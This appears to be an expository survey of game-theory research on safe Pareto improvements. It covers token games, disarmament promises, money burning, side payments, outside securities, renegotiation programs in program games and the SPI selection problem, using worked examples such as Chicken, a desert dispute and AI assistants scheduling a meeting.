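In the desert dispute, the two countries could already send leaders instead of armies, and the contest between leaders happened to match the one between armies. The drivers in ordinary Chicken have no similar option. Each has only two actions, neither is dominated, and any rearrangement of the four outcomes that improves one makes another worse for somebody. Whether an SPI exists therefore depends on what the parties can commit to beyond choosing among their existing actions.

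### Inventing new actions

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider principals who can invent actions for their delegates. The delegates play a token game in which they only announce labels, and the principals agree in advance what outcome each combination of labels will produce. The principals also decide which payoffs the delegates pursue. In Chicken, the labels could be Dare and Swerve with the usual payoffs, including −9 for each delegate if both announce Dare. But the principals have agreed that both cars will swerve in that case. The delegates should choose as they would have in the real game, and each principal gets 3 instead of −9 whenever the cars would have crashed. If the delegates play the equilibrium in which both randomize, they both announce Dare in one game out of 36, and each principal's average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.

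A game has an SPI like this if and only if some outcome that the delegates might reach is not Pareto-optimal, meaning that a lottery over the original outcomes would leave nobody worse off and somebody better off. The principals can then replace that outcome and leave the rest alone. Checking an outcome means solving a linear program, so checking them all takes polynomial time. By contrast, deciding whether an SPI exists is NP-complete if the principals can only change their delegates' payoffs and restrict them to existing actions.

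The search is easy because the principals can improve one outcome at a time. But, as with the leaders in the desert, the delegates have to keep treating a harmless clash as a disaster. If the drivers played in person, both would announce Dare, and one who would otherwise have won 5 would get only 3.

### Promising not to do something

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for SPIs that don't depend on anyone's hidden motives. Proving that a delegate is pursuing altered payoffs is hard, and it seems hopeless if the decision is made in the mind of someone with a stake in it. They therefore study promises that an observer can check by watching what the players do. Such promises can be enforced by courts or by the players' fear of losing a good reputation.

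The simplest is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. In their example, Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. If one demand is high and the other is at least medium, they can't reach a good agreement. Alice is a lawyer and can hide loopholes in the text, which always pays for her. Bob expects this, so he insists on a simple contract, which limits the damage but makes the contract less flexible. Now suppose Alice promises their friends that she won't use loopholes. Bob no longer needs a simple contract. They face the same contest over demands as before, except that every outcome is worth exactly 1 more to each of them. (With the payoffs in the paper, Bob does equally well from simple and flexible contracts once the loopholes are gone. He would have to prefer the flexible one at least slightly for the proof to work, because the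 dominance assumption covers only strict dominance.)

To check whether a disarmament is an SPI, one first removes the dominated actions from both the old game and the new one. The disarmament is an SPI if the reduced games are isomorphic and every new outcome is at least as good for everyone as its counterpart in the old game, with at least one better. It is also an SPI if every new outcome is at least as good for everyone as every old outcome, again with at least one strict improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this second kind of SPI simple, because proving it doesn't require the isomorphism assumption.

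Checking whether a particular disarmament works is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Computer scientists commonly believe that graph isomorphism is harder than problems solvable in polynomial time but easier than NP-complete ones. Deciding whether any disarmament would work is NP-complete, even if only one of two players can disarm. The players can't adjust payoffs, so they have to find a set of actions whose removal leaves a matching game.

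### Token games with real stakes

Token games give the players more freedom, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld use them without fictitious payoffs. In their example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim either the disputed part or the full seaway, which includes some of the other's established territory, and can press its claim by announcement or with its navy. Announcing a claim to the disputed part is better for a country than either way of claiming the full seaway, whatever the other country does. The dominance assumption therefore removes the full claims and leaves this contest over the disputed part:

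| | Announce | Navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Announce** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If both countries expect to win 5, they can't agree on a single settlement, because no lottery over outcomes gives both of them more than 3.5. But they can agree to write "Announce" or "Navy" on pieces of paper, turn the papers over together, and then act so as to produce these payoffs:

| | Token Announce | Token Navy |
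|---|---|---|
| **Token Announce** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| **Token Navy** | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff v has become 0.6v + 2. The two games are isomorphic, so the countries should play them the same way, and neither country is worse off in any cell.

The improvement comes from the full claims, which neither country would have made on its own. If both claim the full seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, they get 8 and −1, a total of 7, which is more than any outcome of the smaller contest gives. To produce payoffs of 5 and 2, the countries choose this outcome with probability 2/3 and the reverse with probability 1/3. To produce −4 each, they toss a coin between two announcements and a naval war over the disputed part.

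War is therefore still possible, but less likely. This is also why the countries can play the game themselves. They pursue the payoffs they will actually get, so nobody has to pretend that a harmless clash is harmful.

The payoffs in the token table are averages, and a country with a payoff of 5 in the table has a one-in-three chance of ending up with −1. In the longer version of the paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld compare such games with pure token games, in which each pair of tokens leads to a single real outcome. Players then get exactly the payoffs listed in the table, but they have far fewer payoffs to choose from. For any fixed number of players, one can find SPIs of either kind in polynomial time.

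### Why the best outcomes must stay put

In a token game with real stakes, the players can't improve one outcome and leave the others unchanged. For the games to match, all of a player's payoffs must change by the same formula, from v to mv + b, where m is positive. The values of m and b can differ between players.

Suppose the players might reach a Pareto-optimal outcome by default. Nobody can gain there unless somebody else loses, so an SPI must leave every payoff in that outcome unchanged. Each of those payoffs is then a fixed point of its player's formula. A straight-line formula with two fixed points leaves every number unchanged, so if a player has different payoffs in two Pareto-optimal default outcomes, none of that player's payoffs can change.

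Sometimes one fixed point is enough to rule out any change. Suppose a payoff of 1 has to stay at 1. If m is below 1, the formula moves every other payoff closer to 1, which lowers those above it. If m is above 1, the formula moves them further from 1, which lowers those below it. A player with payoffs both above and below 1 therefore can't benefit. The formula can help only if the fixed payoff is the player's highest or lowest.

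Sauerberg and Oesterheld turn this argument into a test for two-player games that still have at least two different pairs of payoffs after dominated actions are removed. If none of the remaining outcomes is Pareto-optimal, as in the seaway dispute, an SPI exists. If two or more Pareto-optimal outcomes with different payoffs remain, there is no SPI. If exactly one Pareto-optimal pair of payoffs remains, an SPI exists when each player's payoff in it is that player's highest or lowest. If this is true of only one player, an SPI also requires that the players be able to raise that player's other payoffs without changing the opponent's. If it is true of neither, there is no SPI.

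The desert dispute fails this test. Its peaceful outcomes, worth (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), are all Pareto-optimal, so no token game with real stakes can improve any outcome, including the war. Chicken fails for the same reason. Delegates who pursue fictitious payoffs can avoid this restriction, because the formula then applies only to the payoffs they pursue, not to those their principals receive.

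### Acting on what one would have done

Players can also escape it if they can prove what they would have done by default. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of a player who intends to copy a public figure or follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper. If everyone knows this, the player can promise to act on an altered version of the recommendation, and others can later check whether the player kept the promise.

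If all the players can do this, they can agree, for instance, that both cars will swerve if both drivers would have Dared. An SPI exists whenever at least one outcome left after removing dominated actions is not Pareto-optimal, a condition one can check in polynomial time. These are the same improvements that invented actions and fictitious payoffs allow. They don't require the isomorphism assumption here, because nobody plays a second game.

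The problem is harder if only one player can reveal a default, since the others will react to the altered plan. In the earlier example with two robots, Player 1 could promise not to steal and to work on whichever project she would have chosen while stealing. Player 2 would then stop controlling access, and both would gain. But deciding whether a game has such an SPI is NP-hard. According to Sauerberg and Oesterheld, even checking a proposed solution may be slow, because it may require ruling out every other way of matching the second player's payoffs.

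Sauerberg and Oesterheld concede that it is a strong assumption that players can credibly reveal their defaults. A driver who knows that a double Dare will be harmless has an incentive to claim that he would have Dared, and a recommendation that he could still influence would be weak evidence of what he would have done.

### Burning money

In a later paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld return to token games with real stakes and give the players more ways to adjust payoffs. For example, players can promise to burn money, or destroy something else they value, after certain token outcomes. This can make players better off when the only way to raise one player's payoff also raises the other's, so that the games no longer match. The other player can then restore the match by burning the excess.

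One can see this in their game Chicken with Concede, which gives the second driver an extra option:

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Swerving strictly dominates Conceding, so by default the drivers play ordinary Chicken. A joint agreement can still use the (8, 0) outcome. Lotteries between (1, 5) and (8, 0) improve on both (3, 3) and (5, 1), so (1, 5) is the only Pareto-optimal outcome of ordinary Chicken that remains Pareto-optimal.

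The first driver's payoff of 1 lies between their payoffs of −9 and 5, so none of their payoffs can change. The second driver's highest payoff is 5, so their other payoffs could rise towards it. Without burning, the crash prevents this, because no lottery keeps the first driver at −9 and gives the second more than −9. With burning, the cars can both swerve after a double Dare, for 3 each, and then the first driver burns 12 and the second burns 8. This leaves the first driver at −9 as before and the second at −5. The second driver's payoffs of 1 and 3 rise to about 2.1 and 3.6.

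By Theorem 1, a two-player game has an SPI with money burning in exactly two cases. In the first, no outcome left after removing dominated actions is Pareto-optimal. In the second, exactly one pair of payoffs among those outcomes is Pareto-optimal, it gives at least one player their highest payoff, and that player has some other payoff that can rise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also prove that if plain token games offer no SPI, burning money can create an SPI for only one of the two players.

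### Payments between the players

The drivers can do better by paying each other instead of burning money. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer utility without loss and without any limit on their budgets. The players can then divide any total as they like, so they can produce any token payoffs that add up to no more than the highest total in the original game. (The payoffs must also add up to at least the lowest total, but every SPI meets this condition anyway.)

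In Chicken with Concede, the highest total is 8, and no outcome of ordinary Chicken adds up to more than 6. The drivers can agree on this token game, which turns every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5:

| | Token Dare | Token Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Token Dare** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Token Swerve** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

To produce any of the three positive pairs, the first driver Dares, the second Concedes, and the first gives the second 3, 4 or 5 of the 8. If both drivers play Dare tokens, they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. The lottery is worth −2 to each driver on average. Each driver now does at least as well as before in every cell. If they play the random equilibrium, each driver's average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

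The fixed-point argument still applies, but to totals. If an outcome already has the highest total, nobody can gain from it unless somebody else loses, so its payoffs must stay put. By Theorem 3, an SPI with payments exists if none of the outcomes left after removing dominated actions has the highest total in the game. If some of them do, an SPI exists only if at least one player

- gets the same payoff in all of those highest-total outcomes;
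- has no other payoffs both above and below it;
- has at least one payoff that differs from it.

The theorem holds for any number of players and doesn't require any dominated actions. Suppose the first driver in ordinary Chicken got 6 instead of 5 for winning. The outcome (6, 1) would then be the only one with a total of 7, so both of its payoffs must stay the same. The second driver's 1 lies between −9 and 5, so that driver can't gain. The first driver's 6 is that driver's highest payoff, so the others can rise towards it. The best formula is 0.8v + 1.2, which raises −9 to −6, 1 to 2 and 3 to 3.6. In the original Chicken, (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) all have the highest total, and each driver gets a different payoff in each, so no payment scheme can help.

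Linear programs can quickly determine whether an SPI with burning or payments exists and find the best one by some measure, such as the smallest gain to any player. Sometimes there is no best one. Lowering a player's m may always improve the result, but m can't reach 0, because every outcome would then be worth the same to that player and the token game would no longer match the original.

### Selling a claim on the crash

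If keeping the money saved by avoiding a crash would change the game between the drivers, they can sell it instead. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe how two drivers in ordinary Chicken could write a security, a contract that pays its holder 24 if both choose the Dare token and nothing otherwise. The 24 is the difference between the highest total payoff, 6, and the total after a crash, −18. The drivers sell the security to an outsider, split the price and play the token game. If both choose Dare, the cars swerve and each driver gets 3, then pays the holder 12 and ends up at −9. After any other pair of tokens, they get the usual payoffs. The game is the same as before, except that each driver also gets half the price however they play.

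A buyer who expects the random equilibrium thinks there is a 1/36 chance of two Dares, so the security is worth 24/36, or 2/3. If the buyer pays that much, each driver gets an extra 1/3, and the average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3. No arrangement could give the two drivers more in total.

Theorem 5 covers the general case. It assumes an outside bettor who considers possible exactly those outcomes that remain after removing dominated actions, and who will pay something for any security with a positive expected value. An SPI then exists unless the remaining outcomes all have the same total payoff and no removed outcome has a higher one. If the bettor pays the security's full expected value, as several like-minded bettors might in an auction, the players' expected total equals the highest total in the original game under the bettor's probabilities.

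So even the desert dispute has an SPI with real stakes. The total payoff is −6 in a war and 2 in a peaceful outcome, so the security would pay 8. If each country demands the desert one time in four, the security is worth 8/16 = 0.5, and each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1, the same as it would get by sending leaders.

The arrangement is insurance in reverse, since the players receive a fixed sum in advance and pay out when things go badly. It is an SPI for the players, who don't need to estimate probabilities, but an ordinary gamble for the bettor, who does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also suggest a version without probabilities, in which two groups playing separate games swap their securities.

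The main weakness is that selling the security could change how people play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players make no other commitments before the sale, since a commitment that made a crash more likely could raise the price. They also assume that the players learn nothing from the price, which an escrow account could hide until after play, and that the bettor can't influence the players. The last assumption matters a lot, because someone who has paid 2/3 for a claim on 24 would want both drivers to Dare.

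The players must also be able and willing to pay, which is easier to imagine for a dented car than for a war. Two governments that had just avoided a war would have to pay sums that hurt them as much as the war would have, and they might lack the money or refuse.

### How often SPIs exist in random games

To compare these commitments, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1, repeatedly removed dominated actions, and searched for SPIs. They excluded outside bettors, for whom Theorem 5 already implies that SPIs nearly always exist. As a baseline, they included agreements on a single outcome or lottery that is at least as good for both players as anything the players might reach by default.

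| Commitment | Games with an SPI | Games in which both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed utility functions | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| One agreed outcome or lottery | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Plain token games | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token games with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| One agreed outcome or lottery, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Changed utility functions, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token games with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

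Token games with payments are far ahead in the first column but barely ahead in the second. In 33% of all games, they could help only one player. With random payoffs, two outcomes almost never have the same total, so a single outcome has the highest total. If that outcome remains after removing dominated actions, its payoffs cannot change, but there is a good chance that one of them is its player's highest. That player's other payoffs can then rise while the opponent's stay the same, as in the version of Chicken with a prize of 6. The extra SPIs from money burning also all help only one player.

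A one-sided SPI is still an SPI, because nobody loses. The gains from payments were also fairly large. If games without an SPI count as zero, the best SPI with payments raised the players' combined payoff by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for changed utility functions, plain token games and money burning. But a player who gains nothing from an SPI has little reason to put effort into arranging it.

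The rates also depend on assumptions about rational play. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld also removed actions that a random mixture of other actions strictly dominates, the rate rose from 6.4% to 8.5% for changed utility functions, from 10.6% to 16.4% for money burning, and from 46.3% to 51.6% for token games with payments. The results were similar when they drew payoffs from a bell curve instead.

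### What random payoffs can say about real conflicts

Random games are useful for comparing commitments because every method is tested on the same games, and nobody designed them to favour one. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021) similarly uses random payoffs to study how repeatedly removing dominated actions works in general. But 46.3% is not an estimate of how many real disputes have an SPI, and the real share could be higher or lower.

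Most of the methods depend on dominated actions, which are rare in large random games. The chance that one given action beats another against every opposing action is 1 in 8 in a 3 × 3 game and 1 in 512 in a 9 × 9 game. Dominated actions may be more common in real disputes. Going unarmed, for example, is a bad choice for one country alone, but both countries benefit if both do it, and conflicts often include options like this for reasons other than chance. The rates for changed utility functions and plain token games may therefore be too low for real disputes.

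The rate for payments may be too high. When two parties divide a fixed prize, every peaceful division can have the same total, and random payoffs almost never produce such ties. Ordinary Chicken has such a tie and no SPI with payments. Breaking the tie creates an SPI, but it may be tiny. If the first driver's prize for winning were 5.1 instead of 5, the best SPI would raise that driver's crash payoff only from −9 to about −8.66. The experiment counts an SPI this small as a success, the same as a larger one.

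The experiment's measure of gains also fits costly conflict poorly. It treats all the outcomes left after removing dominated actions as equally likely, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so none can be far worse than the rest. When bargaining could end in war or a carried-out threat, most of the possible gain comes from avoiding one disastrous outcome that may be quite unlikely. To estimate how often SPIs could help in such cases, one would have to sample games in which the parties divide a prize and risk disaster, and then determine which commitments they could actually make.

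## Renegotiation and the fallback after demands clash

Most SPIs described so far give the parties or their delegates a different game to play, and they are safe only if the players treat the new game like the old one. Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé avoid this condition in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Each party keeps its original strategy and adds instructions for what to do if the two strategies clash.

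### Players who have forecasts can still clash

Oesterheld and Conitzer's principals can't say how likely their delegates are to press or yield. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study players who can. Each player has beliefs about which program the other will submit, in the form of probabilities, and submits the program with the highest average payoff given those beliefs. If β_i stands for player i's beliefs, the player chooses p_i to maximize

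E[U_i(p_i, p_j)], with p_j drawn from β_i.

When both players do this, their programs and beliefs together form a subjective equilibrium. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the beliefs can be wrong, so players who each made a sensible choice can still clash.

In the paper's example, two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting between them. They meet only if both assistants choose the same slot out of three.

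| What the assistants choose | First side's payoff | Second side's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first side's favourite slot | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose the second side's favourite slot | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose the remaining slot | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each assistant expects the other to submit one of two programs. A stubborn program always chooses its own side's favourite slot. A flexible program does the same, except that it gives way if the other program is the stubborn one. The stubborn program gets the first assistant 3 against a flexible program and 0 against a stubborn one. Any other program gets it at most 1 against either. The stubborn program is therefore the best choice if the first assistant thinks the probability of facing a flexible program is more than one-third. If both assistants think so, both submit stubborn programs, which choose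 different slots, so no meeting takes place.

Letting the programs read each other doesn't help here, because each assistant had to commit to its program before it knew what the other would submit, and a stubborn program acts the same way whatever the other program contains.

### The renegotiation program

An SPI is again a rule that changes the players' programs without leaving anyone worse off. Here the rule has a separate part for each player:

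f(p) = (f₁(p₁), f₂(p₂)).

Each part depends only on that player's own program, so a player can apply it without knowing what the other player has chosen.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé build such a rule from a renegotiation function, which replaces any outcome of the game with one that is at least as good for both players. For at least one outcome, the replacement must be strictly better for at least one player. If an outcome is already Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither player could gain without the other losing, the function must leave both payoffs unchanged.

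A renegotiation program combines an original strategy with a renegotiation function. In plain words, the paper's Algorithm 1 works like this:

```
Read the other program.

If it is not a renegotiation program:
    play my original strategy against it.

If it is a renegotiation program:
    find the outcome our two original strategies would produce.
    find what each of us proposes instead of that outcome.
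    If the proposals match:
        do my part of the proposal.
    If they differ:
        do my part of the original outcome.
```

A renegotiation program recognizes another by the form of its code, then runs only the two original strategies against each other. This way, neither program has to predict how the other will renegotiate, a process of prediction that could go on forever.

If both players add the same renegotiation function to their programs, the change is an SPI, because the function by definition replaces any outcome of the original strategies with one that is at least as good for both. The assistants could use a function that replaces any pair of different slots with the remaining slot, which is neither side's favourite. Two stubborn assistants would then meet in that slot and get 1 each instead of 0. If one was stubborn and the other flexible, they would still meet in the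 stubborn one's favourite slot.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that players can make improvements like this if they can prove what they would have done by default. Renegotiation programs provide this proof, because each player's original strategy is part of the code that the other program reads.

### Demands of 50% and 80%

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example with higher stakes. Agents A and B are negotiating over what values to give a successor AI, and each must submit a program to a central server at the same time. A's original program demands a 50% share no matter what. B's program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off.

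The renegotiation versions make the same demands. But if both programs are renegotiation versions and their demands clash, each proposes that the two sides try to take over without using any doomsday device. Only one side can win this fight, but both prefer it to the use of a doomsday device.

Suppose that complete control over the successor's values is worth 100 to either side and that the device leaves each side with −200. In a contest without the device, each side has an even chance of winning complete control and loses 30 by competing. The contest is worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 to each side.

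| Programs submitted | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither renegotiates | −200 | −200 |
| Only one renegotiates | −200 | −200 |
| Both renegotiate, but their proposals differ | −200 | −200 |
| Both renegotiate, and their proposals match | 20 | 20 |

Matching proposals leave each side 220 better off, although neither has lowered its demand. The two sides still get only 40 between them, when a deal would have given them 100 to share. If A's original program had accepted 20%, there would have been no clash, and B would have received 80 whether or not anyone renegotiated.

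### Why the demand has to stay the same

B might be tempted to write a different program that demands 50% from ordinary programs but 80% from any program that will renegotiate. B loses much less in a clash with a program that will renegotiate, so B can risk the higher demand.

Against this program, A's original strategy gets 50, because both sides demand half. If A adds the renegotiation clause, B's program demands 80%, the demands clash, and A gets 20 from the contest, 30 less than without the clause. If A suspects that B has written such a program, it has good reason to leave the clause out. But if A leaves it out and B turns out to demand 80% from everyone, the demands clash without renegotiation and the device goes off.

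Algorithm 1 prevents this trick. When both programs renegotiate, B's original strategy responds only to A's original strategy and does not take into account A's willingness to renegotiate. A would therefore face the same demand if it refused to take part, so it gains nothing by refusing. DiGiovanni calls this property participation independence, meaning that an agent makes the same demands as it would if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI.

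A also has to be able to check that B's program has this property. A needs to know what B would have demanded from a program without the clause, so seeing B demand 80% from a program with the clause isn't enough. In a program game, A's program can find the answer in B's code. Human negotiators can rarely prove what they would have demanded under other circumstances.

Even with participation independence, B can still demand more from everyone because it expects clashes to be milder. Suppose B is sure that A would agree to an even split but doesn't know whether A would accept 20%. Without renegotiation, demanding 80% is better than demanding half only if B is at least 89% sure that A will accept. If B can count on the contest as a fallback, being 50% sure is enough. The SPI leaves both sides at least as well off as the same original strategies would have without renegotiation, but A could still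 do worse than if B hadn't known about renegotiation.

### Fighting the war in a model

DiGiovanni also counts simulated war as a form of renegotiation, with the simulation's result as the fallback instead of a real fight. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé mention a simpler version, in which two parties that would otherwise fight over territory hold a lottery for it. Each party's chance of winning the lottery equals its chance of winning the war.

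Suppose the territory is worth 100, a real war would reduce each side's payoff by 30, and A would win with probability 0.6. War is then worth 30 to A and 10 to B on average. A lottery for the territory with the same odds is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so each side is better off by 30.

A lottery improves each side's average result, but it may pick a different winner than the war would have. A side that would have won the war and been left with 70 after losing 30 in the fighting can get nothing from the lottery. A simulation accurate enough to pick the side that would have won avoids this problem, because the winner gets 100 instead of 70 and the loser gets 0 instead of −30.

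A simulation can appeal even to two sides that both overestimate their chances. Suppose each is 90% sure that it would win a war. Each then values war at 60, so no division of the territory satisfies both. But if each also believes that the simulation is accurate, each expects to win that too, and values it at 90. Both will sign, although one of them will lose. They only have to agree on how to find out who would win.

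Both sides therefore have to trust the model, though it can be somewhat inaccurate and still leave them better off than fighting. With these numbers, a side still gains on average if the model understates its chance of winning by less than 30 percentage points. If the war were less destructive, there would be less room for error. The sides must also agree on the model before they know its prediction, because otherwise the predicted loser can demand a different model.

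The inputs are a harder problem, because a good simulation requires information about each side's forces, weapons and plans. A side must reveal a secret weapon for the simulation to count it, but may then lose the advantage of surprise if the agreement later collapses. Each side would also like to exaggerate its strength. Fearon's problem of private information therefore recurs as a dispute about what to put into the model. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé assume that everyone knows all the payoffs, though they expect that one could also construct SPIs for players with private information.

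Finally, the loser still has its army and could fight anyway. If B loses the lottery, it gets nothing by complying, while a real war is still worth 10 to it on average, so it will be tempted to fight unless something binds it to the result. Compliance would be easier to secure if a simulation convinced B that it was certain to lose, because B would then expect −30 from fighting. The doomsday example has a similar weakness, since B could lose the contest and then trigger the device anyway. In a program game, the programs carry out the agreed actions themselves, so each side's commitment includes compliance. This works only as long as the programs control the armies and the device.

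### Why each side would choose to renegotiate

An SPI makes both sides at least as well off if both adopt it, but each side has to decide alone and might worry that offering a fallback will weaken its position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove in Proposition 2 that this worry is unfounded under certain conditions. If a player adds a renegotiation function to any program it considers best, the resulting renegotiation program is at least as good for that player, given the same beliefs.

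To see why, consider any program that the other player might submit. There are three possibilities:

- The other program doesn't renegotiate. The new program then plays the original strategy, and if the other program treats it like the original, the payoff is the same as before.
- The other program renegotiates but makes a different proposal. Both sides then play their original strategies, so the payoff is again the same.
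- The other program renegotiates and makes the same proposal. The player then gets the agreed replacement, which is at least as good as the original outcome.

The new program never does worse, and it does better on average if the player sees any chance of a matching proposal that improves its own payoff.

In the doomsday example, suppose B thinks there is a 90% chance that A will accept 20% and a 10% chance that A will insist on half. B's original program gets it an average of 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 200 = 52, slightly more than the 50 it could get by demanding half. If B adds the clause, its average stays at 52 if it expects no clashes to end in matching proposals, rises to 63 if it expects half to, and rises to 74 if it expects all to. B can therefore decide to add the clause without estimating how likely a match is.

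Proposition 2 goes further than Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem about program equilibria, which showed only that an SPI is one equilibrium among others. It doesn't require the players to expect the same equilibrium, or to be right about each other. But a player who sees no chance of a match is indifferent about renegotiating, so the paper also assumes that indifferent players choose to renegotiate, on the grounds that players plausibly prefer strategies with more opportunities to coordinate.

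### What the result depends on

The argument relies most heavily on an assumption DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé make, that renegotiation won't be punished. Each player must be certain that if the two programs don't renegotiate, the other program will respond to the renegotiation version of the player's program exactly as it would have responded to the original. The player's own original strategy must likewise respond to another renegotiation program as it would to the strategy inside it. They consider this assumption mild because it seems implausible that a player would respond differently to two programs that both treat that player the same way.

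The assumption can fail without anyone intending to punish. As literally described, the flexible program in the scheduling example gives way only to the exact text of the stubborn program. If the first assistant puts its stubborn program inside a renegotiation program, the text no longer matches, so a flexible program that doesn't renegotiate would stop giving way, and the first assistant would get 0 instead of 3. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves have the same weakness, since they defect even if the only difference is an added comment. A flexible program that responded to what the other program does, instead of how it is written, would avoid the problem.

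The proof requires certainty, but a player with some doubt may still prefer to renegotiate. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B will demand 80% and propose the same fallback. The clause is worth 0.1 × 220 = 22 to A on average. The worst kind of punisher would have agreed to an even split but sets off the device when it detects the clause, leaving A 250 worse off. A should include the clause if it thinks the chance of meeting such a program is below about 9%. It is more contentious whether agents would have reason to believe that these programs are so rare.

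The result has other conditions too:

- The players can read each other's code exactly and recognize a renegotiation program by its form.
- The programs are binding, and every program finishes running against every other.
- The players know each other's payoffs.
- They choose their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by committing first.

DiGiovanni reports from unpublished work that the core of the argument doesn't seem to need the last condition, but he hasn't yet checked this precisely. The paper also assumes that the players take part in the program game. Few real negotiations come close to this, although DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé suggest that countries could write climate bills that bind them to policies that depend on the terms of other countries' bills.

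The argument extends to more than two players, but in this version every program has to renegotiate and make the same proposal. If nine countries agree on a fallback and a tenth submits a program that doesn't renegotiate, all ten get the original outcome.

Even with two players, agreement isn't guaranteed. Proposition 2 holds for any renegotiation function, so it gives each player a reason to propose a fallback, but no reason to propose the same one as the other player. In the doomsday example, A might propose an even split and B a contest without the device. Both would prefer either proposal to −200, but the proposals don't match, so the device still goes off. The paper's remedy is to let each program offer a set of acceptable fallbacks, which limits how much the players can lose.

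## Choosing among several safe Pareto improvements

Two parties who both want to avoid a war can still disagree about what should replace it. In the earlier territorial dispute, war is worth 30 to A and 10 to B on average. A lottery with the same odds as war is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, and one with even odds is worth 50 to each, so both sides prefer either lottery to war. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that A might accept only the odds of war while B accepts only even odds. They would then fight over a difference of 10, although A would have been 20 better off than in war by accepting even odds, and B 30 better off by accepting the odds of war.

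Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. In their version of the desert dispute, the countries have a second way to send leaders instead of armies. Under it, if both leaders demand the desert, Aliceland annexes it peacefully, which is worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia. Both countries do better with this outcome or the standoff, worth 1 to each, than with a war, worth −3 to each. If each commission demands the desert one time in four, the average payoffs are as follows.

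| What replaces the war | Aliceland | Bobbesia |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A standoff | 1 | 1 |
| Peaceful annexation by Aliceland | 1.06 | 0.94 |

If Aliceland insists on annexation and Bobbesia on a standoff, both stay at 0.75.

Sometimes a party can't tell which SPI it prefers. Suppose one SPI adds 4 to each side's payoff from war, and another adds 0.5 to each side's payoff from every other outcome. The first is better only if the probability of war is above 1/9, so the parties have to estimate that probability to choose between them, and SPIs were supposed to make that kind of forecast unnecessary.

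Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that the problem is real but argue that a player can benefit from SPIs without solving it. The player can go along with whatever SPI the others demand, provided that it cannot be safely improved further. In the desert dispute, a compliant Bobbesia would get 0.94 instead of 0.75 even under Aliceland's preferred SPI. But Aliceland then has no reason to ask for anything less favourable to itself. If both countries are compliant, they also need a rule for picking an SPI, though Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this a lesser problem.

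They also suggest that players might settle on an SPI that stands out. The desert dispute is symmetric once the unarmed actions are gone, so the standoff is a natural choice. This helps less in the territorial dispute, where even odds and the odds of war both seem natural.

### Offering a set of fallbacks

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* offers a partial solution that doesn't require either side to comply with the other's choice. Each renegotiation program specifies a set of acceptable fallbacks instead of just one. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome that is Pareto-efficient within the overlap. Otherwise, the original conflict outcome remains.

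In the earlier example, two assistants, A and B, are trying to arrange a meeting. Each gets 3 if they meet in its own favourite slot, 1 if they meet in the other's favourite or the third slot, and 0 if they don't meet.

Suppose A will accept its favourite slot and any outcome that is no better than that slot for either side. If B's set is the mirror image, the overlap contains only outcomes worth at most 1 to each, and the best of these is the remaining slot. If B also accepts A's favourite slot, they settle on it and A gets 3. A therefore protects itself against a stubborn B without giving up its chance of the best outcome.

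Offering more could leave A worse off. A coin toss between the two favourite slots is worth 2 to each side, but if A added it to the set, the selection rule might pick the toss even when B would have accepted A's favourite slot. B would also have a reason to stop accepting that slot. So A has reason to offer only fallbacks that give B no more than 1.

Even adding the remaining slot can leave A worse off if A offers the same set to everyone. Suppose that, against some version of B, the sets without that slot would lead to a meeting in A's favourite slot with probability 0.8 and no meeting with probability 0.2. This is worth 2.4 to A and 0.8 to B. The remaining slot is better for B but worse for A, so the rule might pick it instead and leave A with 1. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore let each program adjust its set after reading the other program. A can then add the remaining slot only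 where A would do worse without it.

Both programs must use the same selection rule. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé argue that choosing this rule doesn't start the bargaining over again, because a player can make up for an unfavourable rule by removing outcomes from its set. Agreeing on a rule is then like agreeing on a programming language, where both sides need the same one but neither gains from a particular choice.

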